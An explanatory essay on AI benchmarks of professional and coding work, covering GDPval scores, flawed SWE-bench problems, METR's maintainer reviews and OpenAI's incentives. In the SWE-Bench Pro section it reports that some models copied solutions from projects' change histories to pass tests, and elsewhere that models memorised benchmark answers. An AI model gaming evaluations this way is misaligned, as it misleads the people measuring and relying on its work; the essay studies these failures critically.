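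To test how a model performs with less context, OpenAI's researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work lower on these versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Both findings suggest that the 2025 scores overstated how well the models would have done in an actual job.

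### Scores in 2026

Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. In December 2025, three months after the paper, Altman reported 70% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gives the later scores in the table below. All of these scores include ties.

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

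If GPT-5.5 took as long as GPT-5 and its work took as long to review, trying it once would be about 2.3 times as fast as working without it. Even using a model that never failed would be only about 3.6 times as fast (404 ÷ 113.5), because someone would still have to check all its work. At GPT-5.5's level, faster or less thorough checking would save more time than a better model.

Part of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of work. In 2025 OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its performance improved. Since then the company has trained its models specifically for office documents. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reports that the company trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make slides and spreadsheets that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. These gains are useful, but they may not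 carry over to work that looks different from the benchmark.

OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as EconoTimes noted in an October article on the model's benchmark scores. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it highlighted the same test, on which the new model scored 5.2 points higher.

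### GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs GDPval-AA v2, its own adaptation of OpenAI's dataset. It reports results as Elo ratings, which depend on how a model does against other models. The ratings can therefore still distinguish between models that nearly always match the professionals' work, but they are not comparable with OpenAI's percentages.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point gap means that the higher-rated model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. But Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons, on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of projects that would take weeks and involve many linked tasks and thousands of files.

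Astra may have put less work into the shorter tasks. It used 24 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. Presentation may also matter. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse, and Sol still leads all models on presentation. Appearance already mattered a lot to GDPval's graders in 2025, as Claude's strength in layout and GPT-5's black squares showed. Artificial Analysis has not established the cause, but the two results together suggest that a lower GDPval score does not necessarily mean lower ability at professional work in general.

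### Whole projects

AI agents have scored much lower on tests of complete projects. The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers were paid to do, including animations, architectural designs and video games. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At release, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported 47.6% for Claude on GDPval.

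The two percentages measure different things. A GDPval grader picks the better of two pieces of work, while a client needs the whole project to be usable, and one corrupted file can make the project fail. The freelance projects were also longer and relied more on video and 3D design, which language models handled badly at the time.

Models have improved much since then, but a high benchmark score still doesn't show that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single employer applying its own standard, so the result may not hold for an accountancy firm or a hospital. But an employer would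 want to know whether a model meets the standard it expects of its employees, and a model can win most GDPval comparisons without doing so.

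## Why does Patwardhan say models are being underestimated?

OpenAI introduces its podcast episode of 16 June 2026, *Why Tejal Patwardhan stopped underestimating the models*, with the line "The old tests are getting too easy". The title refers to her own earlier views, not other people's. Two chapter headings, "Why reasoning changed everything" and "What made o1 surprising", suggest that reasoning models changed her mind. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and o1 was OpenAI's first. Other chapters cover why old benchmarks stopped working, how to test models on real science and what AI means for work. OpenAI's notes outline the conversation without quoting her, so they don't show how she argued her points.

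Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, from September 2025, quotes Patwardhan as saying that GDPval let OpenAI measure "how our models perform in the real world — not just on academic tests". She called this a key way to track progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that definition, a test of paid work is much closer to the goal than an exam.

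OpenAI says its own tests have moved in the same direction, from exam questions to fixing software bugs, then to freelance jobs, and then to GDPval.

Old tests can mislead in either direction, though. Once the best models all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation, a model that could do much harder work looks only slightly better than its rivals. But a model can also look more capable than it is because it has seen the answers or found a shortcut. So an old test's flaws are not in themselves evidence that people underestimate AI. That depends on which flaw has the larger effect, and the coding tests Patwardhan worked on had both.

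### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer, which Patwardhan co-wrote in February 2025, scores models by how much money they would have earned on more than 1,400 software jobs that clients posted on the freelance site Upwork. The jobs were worth $1 million in total, ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature.

In the coding jobs, the model changes the software, and automated tests then operate the program as a user would. In the management jobs, the model chooses among several freelancers' proposals and earns the fee if it picks the one the real manager picked. Counting dollars gives more weight to higher-paid jobs, which are usually harder.

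The best model at the time was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the public half of the test, it completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and made the right choice in 44.9% of the management jobs. It would have earned $208,050 out of a possible $500,800, or about 42%.

That result is out of date because several generations of newer models have since replaced the ones tested. SWE-Lancer also covers only software, which is one reason OpenAI later built GDPval. When OpenAI looked for a better coding test in 2026, it did not recommend going back to SWE-Lancer.

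### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a bug in a public software project and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 such problems and keep the 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the test.

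OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

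That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score was already close to that, so the benchmark had little room left to show improvement.

The second fault made models look better than they were. The problems and their solutions are public, and many developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

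OpenAI had first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the developers had added in a later version of the software. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Memory could therefore account for all of the rise, though this doesn't prove that it did.

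OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later that year, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Flawed problems | At least 16% of the set | About 30% of the set |

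Some of the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro make it too easy. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the problems broken. For 9.4% of the set, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other 24.7% mostly had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were vague or misleading. If no fair solution could pass those problems, the highest fair score would be about 75%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Either some of those problems could be solved fairly, or models passed them some other way.

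There is evidence of at least one other way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the problems.

These audits strongly support Patwardhan's view that old tests fail, but only partly support the idea that models are better than their scores. Strict tests hid some of the models' ability, but memorization and copying also inflated their scores.

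Good tests still seem possible to make. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that it used to be almost too easy to write a test on which models scored zero, and that it now takes more cleverness. The speaker points out that similar jumps in ability, including one around the time of GPT-4, had overtaken earlier tests. Agents' Last Exam is evidence that good tests can still be made, since GPT-6 Astra's score of 59.3% leaves plenty of room for improvement. But SWE-Bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in eight months, so a new test may not stay useful for long.

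### How much a model may spend

A test can also underestimate a model by stopping it too soon, as Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, argues in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. GPT-3, released in 2020, could not have done much more with $10 million than with a small budget. A reasoning model can use extra computing power to think for longer or try more approaches, so its ability is now "a function of how much money you put into it". Brown criticises AI companies' safety policies for treating capability as a fixed property of the model.

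How much capability testers elicit from a model can depend on how much they spend. OpenAI's framework calls for testing at the most powerful settings, but testers still have to stop at some budget, and a government or a rich criminal group might spend more. A score would be more informative if the developer published it for several budgets, so readers could see whether it was still rising at the highest one.

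### Forecasts and adoption

People in the field use the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what models can already do and what people have measured or put to use. Patwardhan's argument about tests concerns the measurement part of that gap, though OpenAI's notes on the podcast do not use the term.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd himself had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

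Todd's review supports Patwardhan's experience of being surprised, but leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, so not everyone underestimated progress. People can also misjudge how fast models will improve and still be right about what the models can do today.

The evidence on adoption is harder to interpret. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 16% of US employees said they used AI at work every day, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. If models can match professionals on most GDPval tasks, daily use by one worker in six looks low. Habit, company rules, privacy worries and the effort of checking its output could keep people from using a tool that would help them. But people may also rarely use AI because it doesn't help them much.

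In November 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that some organisations "have struggled to get the results they are expecting" from AI. It advised them to write their own evaluations, which would require them to define what they wanted. The advice is sensible, but a company that sells models has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that its customers need to change.

### Do high scores overstate usefulness?

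In coding, at least, automated tests have greatly overstated how often models' work is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would any contribution. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests.

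Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Some of the models' fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

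METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time.

The result helps explain METR's surprising finding in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Lancer, from the same period, reported a 26.2% success rate on coding jobs. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but more realistic work does not always make models look better. Patwardhan's argument for realistic tests is more convincing as a way to measure models accurately than as a reason to expect them to be better than people think.

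METR does not argue that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. People could therefore have overestimated how useful these models already were while underestimating what they could do with feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

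METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval-AA. The original GDPval avoids part of the problem because professionals, rather than automated tests, judge the work. But it is still open to the objection in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* that a job is much more than a series of separate tasks. OpenAI plans to add interaction and feedback to later versions, which would partly address this.

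### Can OpenAI test its own models fairly?

A high score on a test of useful work helps OpenAI sell its models, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay a release and require expensive safeguards. Readers who distrust the company should therefore suspect that GDPval scores are too high and that biological or cyber risk scores are too low.

Outside experts graded both GDPval and the 2024 biology study without being told which work involved a model, which reduces the room for bias. OpenAI has also published findings that don't flatter it. In its published results, Anthropic's models came first on both SWE-Lancer and GDPval. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a test on which its own models did not lead, and Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, pointed out that even Google's Gemini 3 scored higher than they did. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.2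 had memorised answers.

However, outside graders limit only some kinds of bias. OpenAI chose the occupations, recruited the experts, set the prompts and decided which results to publish, and it reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. Publishing a rival's lead is good evidence that OpenAI did not rig that comparison, but weaker evidence that the test measures the right thing. All AI companies benefit if the public believes that models are close to matching professionals, whichever model ranks first.

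The public tasks are the most useful protection because outsiders can run them without OpenAI's help. Artificial Analysis did so with its own version and found that GPT-6 Astra scored lower than the model it replaced. But published tasks can more easily end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI cited GDPval as a test with less of this risk because experts had written its tasks privately. The risk is still lower for the 1,100 unpublished tasks, but the headline scores come from the 220 that have been public since September 2025.
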